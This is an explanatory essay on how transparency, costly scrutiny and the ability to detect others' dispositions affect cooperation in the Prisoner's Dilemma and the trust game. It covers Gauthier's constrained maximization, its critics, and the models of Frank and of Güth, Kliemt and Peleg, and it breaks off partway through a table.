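# Transparency and the stability of cooperation when scrutiny and exposure are costly

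## The game, the players' dispositions, and the costs of seeing and being seen

In game theory and moral philosophy, a person is transparent to the extent that others can tell, before dealing with him, how he is disposed to treat them. Transparency matters for cooperation because many people will keep bargains only with those who do the same, so they need to know whom they are facing. David Gauthier, a philosopher who based his theory of morality on rational bargaining, argued in *Morals by agreement* (1986) that such people do better relative to cheats as everyone gets better at telling the two apart. But looking into a stranger's character takes time and money, cheats can pass as honest, and openness can hurt the person who is open. Does cooperation survive under these conditions, and do people end up fully transparent to one another?

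The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Suppose they live in different towns, have never met, will never deal with each other again, and agree to post their caps on the same morning. No court will enforce an agreement over a cap. Each must decide whether to send theirs without knowing what the other is doing.

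### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game

Bill and Rose each value their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both send their caps, each gets the other's, worth 2. If neither does, each keeps their own, worth 1. If Bill keeps his cap while Rose sends hers, Bill has two caps, worth 3 in total, and Rose has nothing. In the table, Bill's payoff comes first.

| | Rose cooperates (sends) | Rose defects (keeps) |
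| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bill cooperates (sends)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects (keeps)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 3), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 2), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector, 0). Any symmetric two-player game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. The players need not be selfish, because the payoffs measure how much each player wants an outcome, for whatever reason.

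Bill gets 1 more by keeping his cap (defecting) than by posting it (cooperating), whatever Rose does. If she posts hers, he gets 3 by keeping and 2 by posting. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by posting. Defection therefore dominates cooperation. If he thinks she will cooperate with probability q, he expects 1 + 2q from defecting and 2q from cooperating. Rose reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player could do better by changing their own move alone.

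The argument assumes that Rose's move does not depend on anything about Bill. She cannot see his character or his intentions, so she cannot treat him better for being honest. The argument still holds if Bill learns that Rose has already posted her cap, because he would still gain by keeping his. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) cite a consistent laboratory result by Shafir and Tversky, in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice and 63% did when they did not know it. Capraro and Halpern explain that a player who already knows the other's choice can no longer influence it by accidentally revealing his intentions, while a player who does not know it may suspect that the other can sense them.

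Seeing her partner protects a cooperative player from ending up with 0, and being seen lets her gain from being cooperative.

In the swap, both players have both concerns. The trust game separates these concerns by having one player move first. Rose decides whether to post her cap, and Bill decides whether to post his after hers arrives. If Rose does not trust Bill, she keeps her cap, the game ends and both get 1. If she trusts him and he honours the trust, both get 2. If he betrays her, he gets 3 and she gets 0. Rose can foresee that Bill will prefer 3 to 2, so she keeps her cap.

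The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example of the problem from David Hume, in which two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help, but the one who gets help first has no reason to return it, so "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

In the trust game, unlike the simultaneous swap, Rose can use what she learns about Bill even if he learns nothing about her. Only she has a reason to examine the other player, so only Bill has anything to show or hide. Suppose Rose meets someone at random from the people in Bill's position, a share x of whom are trustworthy. Trusting brings her 2x on average and refusing brings her 1, so she does better by trusting when x is above 1/2. Below that, she needs some way to tell who is trustworthy.

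### Dispositions, and how well others can read them

A disposition is a settled way of choosing, and an act is what it leads someone to do on one occasion. Posting a cap is an act, which may come from a disposition to post caps to people who share that disposition. Bill has or lacks this disposition before he hears of Rose.

Gauthier built his theory on two dispositions. A "straightforward maximizer" always does what best serves his own utility. A "constrained maximizer" refrains from doing so to reach an outcome that is fair and efficient. Plainer names for them are *defector* and *conditional cooperator*. In a one-shot dilemma, a defector always defects, because that pays best at the moment of choice. A conditional cooperator cooperates with those she takes to be cooperators and defects on everyone else. Someone who cooperated with everyone would get 0 from every defector.

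A conditional cooperator acts on what she takes her partner to be, and she can be wrong in two ways. If she mistakes a defector for a cooperator, she gets 0 instead of the 1 she would have got by judging correctly. If she and another conditional cooperator mistake each other for defectors, each gets 1 instead of 2. Gauthier's claim covers both errors, since it requires constrained maximizers to be reasonably able to identify one another and to avoid misidentifying straightforward maximizers.

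Her rule depends on the partner's disposition because a rule that depended only on the partner's move could be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two players each resolve to do whatever the other does, they might both cooperate or both defect, and their resolutions don't determine which.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two accounts in Gauthier's text of what keeps a player disposed to cooperate when cheating would gain him more. On the first, the disposition is a mechanism, such as a hard-wired trait or a strong habit, that makes him cooperate whatever he would prefer at the time. On the second, it is a preference, in that he has come to care more about cooperating with like-minded people than about the extra gain from cheating them. If the second account is right, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 measure only the material results and omit a further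 satisfaction that a conditional cooperator gets.

The issue matters in practice because a disposition that its owner can drop at will is poor evidence of what he will do. In the trust game, Bill could be perfectly trustworthy until Rose's cap arrives and then change his mind. MacIntosh raises this objection about players who go second. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) also objects that Gauthier never specifies how agents would come to constrain themselves. Research on detection can proceed without settling the issue, as long as whatever disposition Rose detects in Bill is still there when he acts.

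Players are *transparent* if others can read their dispositions with certainty, *translucent* if others can read them better than chance but not perfectly, and *opaque* if others can learn nothing about them. "Partial transparency" is a looser term for any case where others learn something but not everything. Nobody thinks human beings are fully transparent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but firms and countries that must deliberate in public before acting may be easier to read than individuals.

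Capraro and Halpern use "translucent" in a slightly different sense from Gauthier, because what others may detect is a change of plan rather than a standing trait. Their player intends to cooperate, considers switching, and believes that with some probability the other player will notice the switch and defect too. They mention widened pupils and a poker player's "tells" as ways the switch can show. Their model depends entirely on what the player *believes* about his own visibility, and such beliefs are not very accurate. They cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how detectable their lies were. A person who wrongly thinks that others can see through him may cooperate for that reason alone, but if he defects, how he fares depends on what others can actually see.

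### Three costs

If Bill and Rose can find out about each other at a cost, we need to distinguish three kinds of cost that are easy to confuse.

| Cost | Who bears it | What it is | In the cap swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrutiny cost, c | The player who looks | The price of finding out a partner's disposition | Rose spends an evening tracking down people who have dealt with Bill |
| Concealment cost, k | A defector | The price of passing as a cooperator | Bill, who means to keep both caps, buys himself glowing reviews |
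| Exposure cost, e_C for cooperators and e_D for defectors | The player who is open to inspection | What openness itself costs, apart from how the partner then plays | Bill hands over his address and trading history, and someone misuses them |

A defector who incurs the concealment cost k is a *mimic*. If k is 0.5 and the disguise works, he nets 2.5 from a conditional cooperator. If Rose has a scrutiny cost of 0.25 and reads her partner correctly, she nets 1.75 from a cooperator and 0.75 from a defector.

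Information is free in Capraro and Halpern's model, so it has no scrutiny costs. They contrast it with Solan and Yariv's "games with espionage", in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's planned move. The price of that information is a scrutiny cost, although the buyer learns about a move rather than a disposition.

Exposure costs need the most care, because they are easily confused with losses in the game itself. When Rose finds Bill out and keeps her cap, he gets 1 instead of 3. The payoffs already include that loss of 2, so it is not an exposure cost. Bill bears an exposure cost if the story then gets around and his neighbours shun him. Capraro and Halpern make the same distinction. A player who plans to defect may worry that his opponent will discover the plan and defect too, or that other people in his social group will discover it and think worse of him. To model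 the second worry, they give each player an extra partner who represents his social network and may or may not observe what he did.

Exposure also harms honest people. A conditional cooperator who opens her correspondence to a stranger loses her privacy and perhaps the secrecy of her business plans, even if every letter confirms that she keeps her word. Her loss can be larger or smaller than a defector's, so the two losses have separate symbols. Scrutiny can also become easier without exposure becoming less harmful. A free public register of everyone's past dealings would bring c close to zero for Rose but could leave Bill more exposed than before.

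### How much detection is enough

Set all three costs at zero and take a defector who meets a conditional cooperator. Let d be the chance that she finds him out. With probability 1 − d she takes him for a cooperator, she cooperates, and he gets T. With probability d she sees what he is, she defects, and he gets P. On average he can expect

(1 − d)T + dP = T − d(T − P).

If he had been a conditional cooperator himself, and she had recognised him as one, he would have got R. Being a defector therefore stops paying when T − d(T − P) falls to R, which happens at

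d = (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the *detection benchmark*. The numerator is what a cheat gains over honest dealing if he gets away with it, and the denominator is the difference between getting away with it and getting caught. In the running example, the defector expects 3 − 2d against a cooperator's 2, so the benchmark is 1/2. A bigger temptation raises the benchmark. If the other payoffs stayed the same, it would be 3/4 with T at 5 and 1/3 with T at 2.5. Unlike the dominance argument, the benchmark depends on the sizes of the payoffs and not only on their order. The same calculation applies to Bill in the trust game, provided that Rose trusts everyone she has not found out.

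The calculation assumes that the partner is a conditional cooperator. Capraro and Halpern relax this assumption. In their version of the dilemma, cooperating gives the other player a benefit at a smaller cost to oneself. A benefit of 2 and a cost of 1 produce payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which are those of the running example with 1 subtracted from each. They prove that cooperating is rational if and only if α × β × benefit > cost, where α is the chance, as the player sees it, that the other will notice a switch to defection, and β is the chance that the other would otherwise cooperate. With these payoffs, α has to be above 1/2 if β is 1, as before, and above 0.625 if β is 0.8. If β is 1/2, α would have to be above 1, so no degree of visibility is enough. However, their cooperator cannot tell whom he faces, so he bears the full cost of cooperating with people who were going to defect anyway,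 which a conditional cooperator who can spot such people avoids.

The benchmark also assumes that conditional cooperators always recognise one another. If they sometimes fail to, they earn less than 2 from each other on average, and the probability of detecting a defector must exceed 1/2 for defectors to do worse.

The benchmark compares two *dispositions*, but the dominance argument still holds for acts. Once Rose has formed her opinion of Bill and posted her cap, Bill gains 1 by keeping his own cap, however good she is at reading people.

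### Stable mixtures

Suppose many such people meet at random, and types that earn more become more common because others copy them or they leave more descendants. A mix of types is stable when all its types earn the same and small disturbances correct themselves. For example, if a few extra defectors turn up, defectors start to earn less than cooperators, and their share falls back. A population of a single type is stable if a few newcomers of any other type would earn less than the residents. The same test applies to x, the share of cooperators, and to y, the share of players who scrutinise their partners.

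In the simplest case, players are opaque. If cooperators assume every stranger is also a cooperator, they earn 2x on average and defectors earn 1 + 2x. Defectors do better at every value of x, so the only stable population has no cooperators.

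## 1986 to 1994: Gauthier's argument that better detection favours cooperators

Conditional cooperators die out if people cannot tell how others are disposed to act. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier asked how conditional cooperators would do if people could tell, first perfectly and then only fairly well. He needed an answer because of an old puzzle about keeping agreements.

### Why keep a fair bargain?

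In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes describes a character called the Foole, who accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them counts as injustice. But the Foole doubts that anyone has a reason to keep an agreement once breaking it would benefit them more. Hobbes's answer was a sovereign strong enough to punish people who break their word. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, reads Gauthier as seeking a moral answer instead of a political one, so that people would hold themselves to their agreements without a sovereign.

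Gauthier first asks what terms rational bargainers would accept. Under his rule, "minimax relative concession", they choose the outcome that keeps the largest concession as small as possible, measuring each person's concession as a share of the most that person could have gained. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that in a case as simple as the cap swap, any adequate bargaining rule would tell both players to cooperate. The difficulty comes after they agree, on the morning when Bill and Rose are due to post their caps, because each would gain 1 by keeping theirs.

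MacIntosh sets out Gauthier's reply in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with like-minded people, because having it brings more utility than lacking it. Second, it is rational for someone who has the disposition to act on it. The first step depends on detection, because the disposition benefits someone only if other people notice it and treat them better as a result.

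Gauthier also argued against relying on a sovereign to enforce cooperation, because enforcement uses resources. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* disputes this, arguing that if everyone threatens to return to universal defection after the first breach, and the threat works, it uses no resources because nobody has to carry it out. That only helps people who will deal with each other again, which Bill and Rose will not.

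Gauthier's cooperators also care about the terms on offer. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, describes Gauthier's distinction between "narrowly compliant" people, who join only arrangements that are close to fair and efficient, and "broadly compliant" people, who join any arrangement that beats having none. Being easy to read is a disadvantage for a broadly compliant person, because others who know her disposition will offer her very little. Gauthier defends only narrow compliance. The distinction makes no difference in the cap swap, which has just one sensible bargain.

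### When everyone can see

Gauthier compares two calculations, the first of which favours the Foole. It assumes that a partner will cooperate with probability x, whatever one's own disposition. A defector then gets 3 from cooperative partners and 1 from the rest, which averages 1 + 2x. A conditional cooperator gets 2 from cooperative partners and defects against the rest to get 1, which averages 1 + x, less than the defector's average whenever x is above zero.

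But these two averages can't both describe the same meetings. Whenever a defector takes 3 from a cooperator, the cooperator gets 0, yet her average counts 1 for every meeting with a defector. Her average is correct only if she recognises every defector, but the defectors' average includes meetings in which she fails to.

In the second calculation everyone is transparent. Cooperators recognise a defector and refuse to make agreements with him, so he gets 1 from everyone he meets. A conditional cooperator gets 2 from her own kind and 1 from defectors, or 1 + x on average. She does better than a defector whenever there is anyone else like her. If one person in ten is a cooperator, she averages 1.1 and the defector averages 1.

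The calculations differ in whether they treat a partner's behaviour as depending on one's own disposition. Standard game theory assumes that a player's beliefs about the others stay the same when he considers changing his plan. Capraro and Halpern's model drops this assumption.

The second calculation has a gap even when people can see each other's dispositions perfectly. Mintoff explains the gap and attributes the point to several critics, including Holly Smith and Jordan Howard Sobel. As Gauthier words it, a constrained maximizer cooperates when she expects enough cooperation from the other side. Her choice therefore depends on her partner's move rather than his disposition, so Rose and Bill might both post or both wait, even if each knows that the other is a constrained maximizer.

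The obvious repair is to have Rose cooperate with anyone she believes to be a conditional cooperator, in which case both of them post. But this defines a conditional cooperator as someone who cooperates with conditional cooperators, and nobody can look for such a person without already knowing what one is. Mintoff reports that Smith rejected a similar proposal on this ground.

The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for another property that cooperators have and defectors lack. One of his candidates is being ready to return cooperation when moving second. In the trust game, this means being ready to post one's cap after the other person's has arrived. Defectors lack this property, and Rose can understand it without first understanding "conditional cooperator". She can post her cap to anyone who has it, provided she has it herself.

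This seems to be the best reply, but it depends on which kinds of people exist. Someone might send his cap after receiving the other player's, yet keep it when both have to post at the same time. He would pass Campbell's test and get 3. Gauthier rules out this case only by considering just two dispositions, a restriction that Mintoff identifies as an unstated assumption of the argument. Computer scientists later encountered the same problem in programs that read each other's code.

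### When people can see only partly

People are not transparent, so Gauthier needed a version of his argument for translucent people. In his 1975 essay "Reason and Maximization", he had argued that a constrained maximizer must expect more than a straightforward maximizer, because only the constrained maximizer has some chance of making and carrying out an agreement. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* corrects this inference by requiring that the chance of success be large enough to outweigh the losses from being exploited. If exploitation leaves a cooperator with 0, mutual cooperation gives her 2 and mutual defection gives her 1, she needs a better than even chance of success.

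Gauthier's 1986 argument includes those losses. Let m be the chance that two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other, and let w be the chance that a defector who meets a conditional cooperator exploits them. Everyone's baseline is P, the payoff from mutual defection.

A conditional cooperator meets another with probability x. With probability m they recognise each other, and she gains R − P. She meets a defector with probability 1 − x. With probability w he exploits her, and she loses P − S. Her average is

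P + xm(R − P) − (1 − x)w(P − S).

A defector gains only by exploiting cooperators, so his average is

P + xw(T − P).

The conditional cooperator does better when

m/w > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − x)/x] × (P − S)/(R − P).

Esmaeili reproduces Gauthier's derivation, which sets T at 1 and S at 0. With those values put in, the two conditions match exactly.

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second accounts for the cooperator's losses to defectors, and it grows as defectors become more common. In the running example, the right-hand side equals 1 + 1/x, so m must be more than three times w when half the population are cooperators, and more than eleven times w when only a tenth are. The last column of the table applies this condition to the case where cooperators recognise each other nine times in ten.

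| Share of cooperators, x | m/w must exceed | w must stay below, if m = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.009 |

In a population of almost all cooperators, the requirement falls to just above 2. If cooperators also always recognise each other, w only has to be below 1/2, which is the same as the detection benchmark.

Solved for x, the condition is that cooperators earn more than defectors, and so spread, when their share of the population exceeds w/(m − w). Below that share, they earn less and decline. If m is 0.9 and w is 0.3, the threshold is one half. Gauthier claimed that a population of constrained maximizers would be stable, and by this formula it is whenever m is more than twice w. But a population of defectors is also stable unless w is zero. The argument explains how cooperation persists once there are enough cooperators,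 but not how they reach that number.

Gauthier's definition gives constrained maximizers some protection while they are few. Mintoff quotes a passage in which the constrained maximizer acts on her disposition only if she expects more from doing so than from universal non-cooperation. With x at 0.1, m at 0.9 and w at 0.3, trusting everyone who looked honest would bring her 0.82 on average, so she would defect instead and get 1. That stops her losses, but she is then behaving like a defector. In a narrow range, where x is still 0.1 and m is between nine and eleven times w, cooperating brings her more than 1 but defectors still do better.

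Gauthier's version of w is the probability that the cooperator fails to recognise the defector and the defector recognises the cooperator. In a simple Prisoner's Dilemma, the second condition makes no difference, because the defector defects whether or not he recognises her. It matters only if he has to choose his victims first, for example by proposing swaps to people who look trusting.

The formula also leaves out cases in which one cooperator recognises the other but not the reverse. The one who misjudges keeps her cap and gets 3, while the other gets 0. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. Suppose each of two cooperators recognises the other independently with probability 0.9. Both succeed 81% of the time, and if every other meeting counts as mutual defection, each averages 1.81. Including accidental exploitation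 raises the average to 1.90, because a 3 and a 0 add up to more than two 1s. If the exploited player's payoff were much lower, including these cases would lower the average instead.

Franssen also discusses the limits on m and w, which can't vary freely because both depend on how readily cooperators trust people. Someone who trusts everyone will recognize every fellow cooperator but never detect a defector. Greater suspicion can improve a cooperator's relative position while lowering her payoff. Suppose half the population are cooperators and, by becoming more wary, they reduce m from 0.9 to 0.6 and w from 0.3 to 0.1. The average payoff falls from 1.30 for both types to 1.25 for cooperators and 1.10 for defectors.

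### When both sides look harder

Gauthier thought cooperators had to work at their ability to read people. In a passage that Esmaeili quotes, he grants that constraint can look irrational to someone who reads people badly, but replies that the irrational thing is "the failure to cultivate or exercise the ability to detect others' sincerity or insincerity". But defectors can practise too, and if they become better at spotting trusting people, cooperators might be no better off.

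Gauthier argues that if cooperators and defectors both get better at detecting who is which, cooperators benefit more. Defectors can spot victims more easily, but those victims can also spot them more easily, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel. Cooperators gain from finding each other more easily, and nothing offsets that gain. Each cooperator's improvement makes the other's more useful, because two cooperators work together only if both recognise a partner.

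A simple model shows this. Suppose half the population are cooperators and half are defectors, and both types judge others correctly with probability s, where 0.5 is chance. Two cooperators recognise each other with probability s × s. A defector exploits a cooperator when he judges her correctly and she misjudges him, which has probability s × (1 − s).

| Accuracy, s | m | w | Cooperator's average | Defector's average |
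| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

If only defectors improved from 0.5 to 0.6, w would rise from 0.25 to 0.30. If cooperators made the same improvement, w would instead be 0.24, close to its original value. If only Rose improved, her chance of a successful match with Bill would rise from 0.25 to 0.30, and if Bill improved too, it would reach 0.36.

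Gauthier's conclusion still holds if defectors don't need to pick their victims. Practice then doesn't help them, so there is no gain to offset. They exploit every cooperator who misjudges them, which makes w higher at each level of accuracy and moves the break-even point from 0.75 to about 0.79.

Gauthier concludes that cooperators gain ground on defectors as detection improves. This doesn't imply that people become fully transparent, and his argument requires only that constrained maximizers be reasonably able to tell cooperators from defectors. In the table, the two types do equally well at an accuracy of 0.75, and cooperators do better at any higher accuracy. The comparison doesn't settle whether detection would keep improving past that point, which depends on the costs and benefits of each further improvement.

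The argument also depends on several premises:

- **Both types improve at about the same rate.** If defectors alone practise, w rises and m stays where it was.
- **Improvement is worth its cost.** Gauthier compares gains after subtracting what it costs to achieve them, while the table leaves costs out. The gains can be small. Where nearly everyone is honest, a cooperator loses little by trusting people without looking, and later models that put a price on looking start from this fact.
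- **Concealment doesn't improve as fast as detection.** Suppose accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in every respect except one: defectors learn to hide, so cooperators still catch them only 60% of the time. Then m is 0.81 and w is 0.36. Defectors average 1.36 and cooperators 1.225, so defectors stay ahead.
- **Being readable has no other price.** The only consequence of being seen is how the partner then plays.
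- **There are enough cooperators to begin with.** If they make up a tenth of the population, accuracy has to pass about 0.92 before they do better than defectors.

The premise about concealment is the weakest of these. Gauthier's argument requires cooperators to get better at detecting defectors, but defectors have a strong reason to practise avoiding detection. The table does not account for that practice.

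### Sincerity against successful pretence

The formula uses population averages, but Bill's best choice depends on his own natural ability to deceive. Suppose everyone around him is a conditional cooperator and they recognise each other nine times in ten. If he is sincere, he averages 1.9. If he is a defector who can fool them with probability f, he averages 1 + 2f. He therefore does better by pretending if he can fool them more than 45% of the time, or more than 70% if the disguise lowers his payoff by 0.5.

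Parfit (2001) observes that it would be best to *appear* trustworthy while remaining prudent, but he grants Gauthier, for the sake of argument, that people are too translucent to get away with this. He objects instead that if the benefits of having a disposition made it rational to act on it, the same would be true of a disposition to carry out one's threats. This objection concerns Gauthier's second step, from having the disposition to acting on it. The first step still depends on people being too translucent to fake trustworthiness.

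Other critics did not grant that people are as readable as Gauthier requires. Mintoff's survey of the debate lists Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*, among the discussions of this question. It also lists Smith among those who objected that Gauthier offers too narrow a choice of dispositions. The two complaints are more serious together, because the most successful pretender may be someone who is honest nearly all the time.

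Suppose Bill deals honestly on nineteen occasions out of twenty and cheats on the twentieth. If others accept him as readily as they accept a fully sincere person, his average payoff is 1.945, compared with 1.9 for the sincere person. A defender of Gauthier can reply that others may notice even a small reservation about honesty. If they therefore accept Bill less than about 86% of the time, instead of 90%, he would do better to be sincere. So the argument for complete sincerity requires people to notice very small differences in character, much smaller than those they must notice for the argument against being an outright cheat to work.

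How people detect a disposition also matters. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* notes that many interpreters, including Sayre-McCord, take Gauthier's argument to assume that interaction has several stages. Translucency is more plausible if people can learn someone's disposition from his earlier dealings. But a defector can behave well for as long as his record is worth more to him than what he would gain by defecting, and self-interest then explains his good behaviour without any special disposition. Gauthier therefore needs people to be able to tell a cooperator from a defector even when both have spotless records.

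Whether Gauthier's argument gives someone a reason to be sincere therefore depends on how well others can read him. It gives Bill a reason to be sincere with people who can read him well, but not with a neighbour he can recognise as credulous. A good enough liar would have no reason to be sincere with anyone. Gauthier could answer that few people lie that well and that most of us give ourselves away. That may be true, but settling it requires evidence about human beings, which the theory of rational choice doesn't supply.

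### When both players are choosing

All these calculations treat x as given. Bill asks which type would do better in a population with a certain share of cooperators. But if everyone else is rational too, they are asking the same question, and x depends on their answers.

Franssen argues that Gauthier's argument applies only to a single actor who enters a population of rule-followers, people who did not rationally choose their dispositions. He concludes that when two rational actors face each other, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

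Mintoff presses a similar objection in Gauthier's own terms. Gauthier calls a choice *parametric* when the chooser treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, and *strategic* when the chooser has to allow for the fact that others are choosing too. He treats cooperating or defecting as a strategic choice but the choice of a disposition as a parametric one, which looks inconsistent. Gauthier might reply that nobody really has to choose a disposition, since in *Morals by Agreement* he calls the choice a "heuristic device" for expressing the idea that a rational disposition is one that maximizes utility. Mintoff doesn't think this answers the objection, because whether *having* a disposition maximizes utility still depends on whether other people's dispositions are fixed.

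For transparent people the objection has little force, provided that cooperators who recognise each other do cooperate. Becoming a conditional cooperator then gives Bill 2 instead of 1 if Rose is also a conditional cooperator, and 1 either way if she isn't, so he can't lose by it. This changes when people can only partly see each other's dispositions. With m at 0.9 and w at 0.25, the choice of dispositions becomes a game of its own, with Bill's average payoff again listed first.

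| | Rose becomes a conditional cooperator | Rose becomes a defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bill becomes a conditional cooperator** | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.75, 1.5 |
| **Bill becomes a defector** | 1.5, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

Bill should make the same choice as Rose, whether she becomes a cooperator or a defector. The game has two equilibria in which both make the same definite choice. Both players prefer the cooperative one, but they have no guarantee of reaching it. Bill should become a cooperator only if he thinks there is more than about a 38% chance that Rose will. Rose is in the same position, so her choice depends on how confident she thinks he is that she will cooperate.

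*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds the requirement that how well each player can detect dispositions must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Rose reads people superbly but Bill thinks she is guessing. He sees no advantage in becoming a cooperator, so he becomes a defector. She finds him out, and both get 1. Telling Bill how good she is would help but would not be enough by itself. If he believes that she takes him for a poor judge, he will expect her to become a defector and will become one too. The table above assumes that both players know all its numbers and know that the other knows them.

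Gauthier's defenders could drop the idea of choice. If people copy those who are doing well, cooperators will spread wherever m/w is high enough for their current share of the population, and nobody has to know how good anyone is at detection. This answers both Franssen and the demand for common knowledge, but it abandons Gauthier's aim of showing that constrained maximization is rational.

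## From 1987: What happens when looking at others costs something

In the comparisons so far, people read each other's characters at no cost, so nobody has a reason to stop. In the late 1980s the economist Robert Frank added a cost. In his model, cooperators examine others while defectors are common and stop once defectors are rare, so some defectors always survive.

### Frank's goggles

Frank (1987) opens *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* with blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Frank asks which tastes people would have if tastes survived by helping their owners in such situations, and concludes they would differ greatly from the ones economists usually assume. Harrington (1989) published a comment on the article in the *American Economic Review*, and Frank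 (1989) replied.

*Explaining Tastes*, a set of teaching notes for a chapter of Frank's microeconomics textbook, works through an example with payoffs of 8, 6, 4 and 0. A cooperator can pay 1 for goggles that let her identify other cooperators. If all the cooperators buy them, they deal only with each other and net 5 each, while the defectors are left with each other and get 4. A cooperator without goggles meets people at random and averages 6x, where x is the share of cooperators in the population. Goggles are therefore worth buying when 6x is below 5, or when cooperators make up less than five sixths of the population.

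When cooperators make up less than five sixths of the population, they buy goggles, earn more than defectors and become more common. Above five sixths, they stop buying goggles. The defectors' average payoff then jumps from 4 to more than 7, because nothing prevents them from meeting cooperators, and defectors become more common. The share of cooperators therefore returns to five sixths from either side. At that point, the two types earn the same only if some cooperators wear goggles and others don't.

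In general, a cooperator who looks gets R − c and one who doesn't gets xR + (1 − x)S. These are equal when

x = 1 − c/(R − S).

In the running example, where R is 2 and S is 0, a scrutiny cost of 0.5 gives 75% cooperators and a cost of 0.1 gives 95%, so defectors are more common when scrutiny costs more. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on his forehead. Cooperators could then avoid defectors at no cost, and defectors would die out. An exercise in *Explaining Tastes* instead adds a tax on choosing partners. With a cost of 10 already in place, a tax of 15 brings the cooperators' share to one half.

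The formula also implies that people tolerate fewer defectors when being cheated hurts more. If S fell from 0 to −2, a scrutiny cost of 0.5 would give 87.5% cooperators instead of 75%. Frank made a similar point in *Passions within Reason* (1988). According to Myagkov and Orbell's *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, he argued that evolution favors greater investment in scrutiny when encounters with cheats do more harm.

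Cooperators survive in this model only if R − c exceeds P. In the teaching notes, when P, the payoff defectors get from dealing with each other, rises from 4 to 5.5, cooperators who look still net 5, so they eventually die out.

In Gauthier's formula, cooperators need to be fairly common before they can spread, a problem he left open. Frank's model lets them spread from any starting share, however small, by assuming that a cooperator who pays c always finds another cooperator. If Rose instead has to pay for each stranger she examines, and one person in a hundred is a cooperator, she will examine a hundred on average before she finds a partner. At 0.1 each, she spends 10 to gain 1. She would break even only if one person in ten were a cooperator.

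### A trust game with and without looking

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, drop this assumption. Each player meets one stranger at random and must deal with that stranger or nobody. The two play the trust game, with Rose moving first and Bill second.

Players differ in two ways. Some are trustworthy, meaning their conscience is strong enough to stop them cheating. Bill gains 1 by keeping his cap after Rose's arrives, so he posts it only if his guilt at keeping it would outweigh that gain. Guilt affects what he chooses, but only material payoffs determine which types of player spread. Güth and Kliemt call this method the "indirect evolutionary approach". It treats a disposition as a preference, which is one of the two accounts MacIntosh found in Gauthier.

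Some players are informed, meaning they can see whether a partner is trustworthy, while the rest know only the share x of trustworthy people in the population. Being informed costs C in every encounter but is useful only to the player who moves first. Each player moves first half the time, so the scrutiny cost per first move, c, is 2C. Since information matters only to first movers and conscience only to second movers, we can work out separately how x and the share of informed players, y, will change.

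Take Rose's side. If she looks, she trusts the trustworthy and refuses everyone else, so she averages xR + (1 − x)P − c. If she doesn't look, she has to treat all strangers alike. As before, she trusts them when x is above 1/2, or (P − S)/(R − S) in general, and otherwise refuses them. Compared with not looking, looking gains her

- x(R − P) − c when she would otherwise refuse everyone
- (1 − x)(P − S) − c when she would otherwise trust everyone.

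By looking, she can find a trustworthy partner she would otherwise have turned away when most people are untrustworthy, or avoid a cheat when most are trustworthy. Looking does little for her if nearly everyone is of the same type, so it is worthwhile only when x lies between c/(R − P) and 1 − c/(P − S). This range exists only if c is below (R − P)(P − S)/(R − S), which is 0.5 in the running example.

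Now take Bill's side. Compared with being a cheat, being trustworthy gains him

- y(R − P) when uninformed players refuse everyone
- y(T − P) − (T − R) when uninformed players trust everyone.

In the first case, players trust only if they have looked and found their partner trustworthy, so having a conscience is an advantage as long as anyone looks. In the second case, it is an advantage only if y, the share of people who look, exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). This is the same threshold as in the detection benchmark, where the chance that a partner detects an untrustworthy player takes the place of y.

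Both shares stop changing when x is 1 − c/(P − S) and y is (T − R)/(T − P). If c is 0.1, 90% of players are trustworthy and half the population looks at this *rest point*. Rose averages 1.8 whether she looks or not. Bill averages 2 whether he is honest or cheats, because cheating earns him 3 from the half of his partners who don't look and 1 from the half who do.

| Scrutiny cost, c | Looking pays when x is between | Trustworthy at the rest point | Looking at the rest point | First mover's average |
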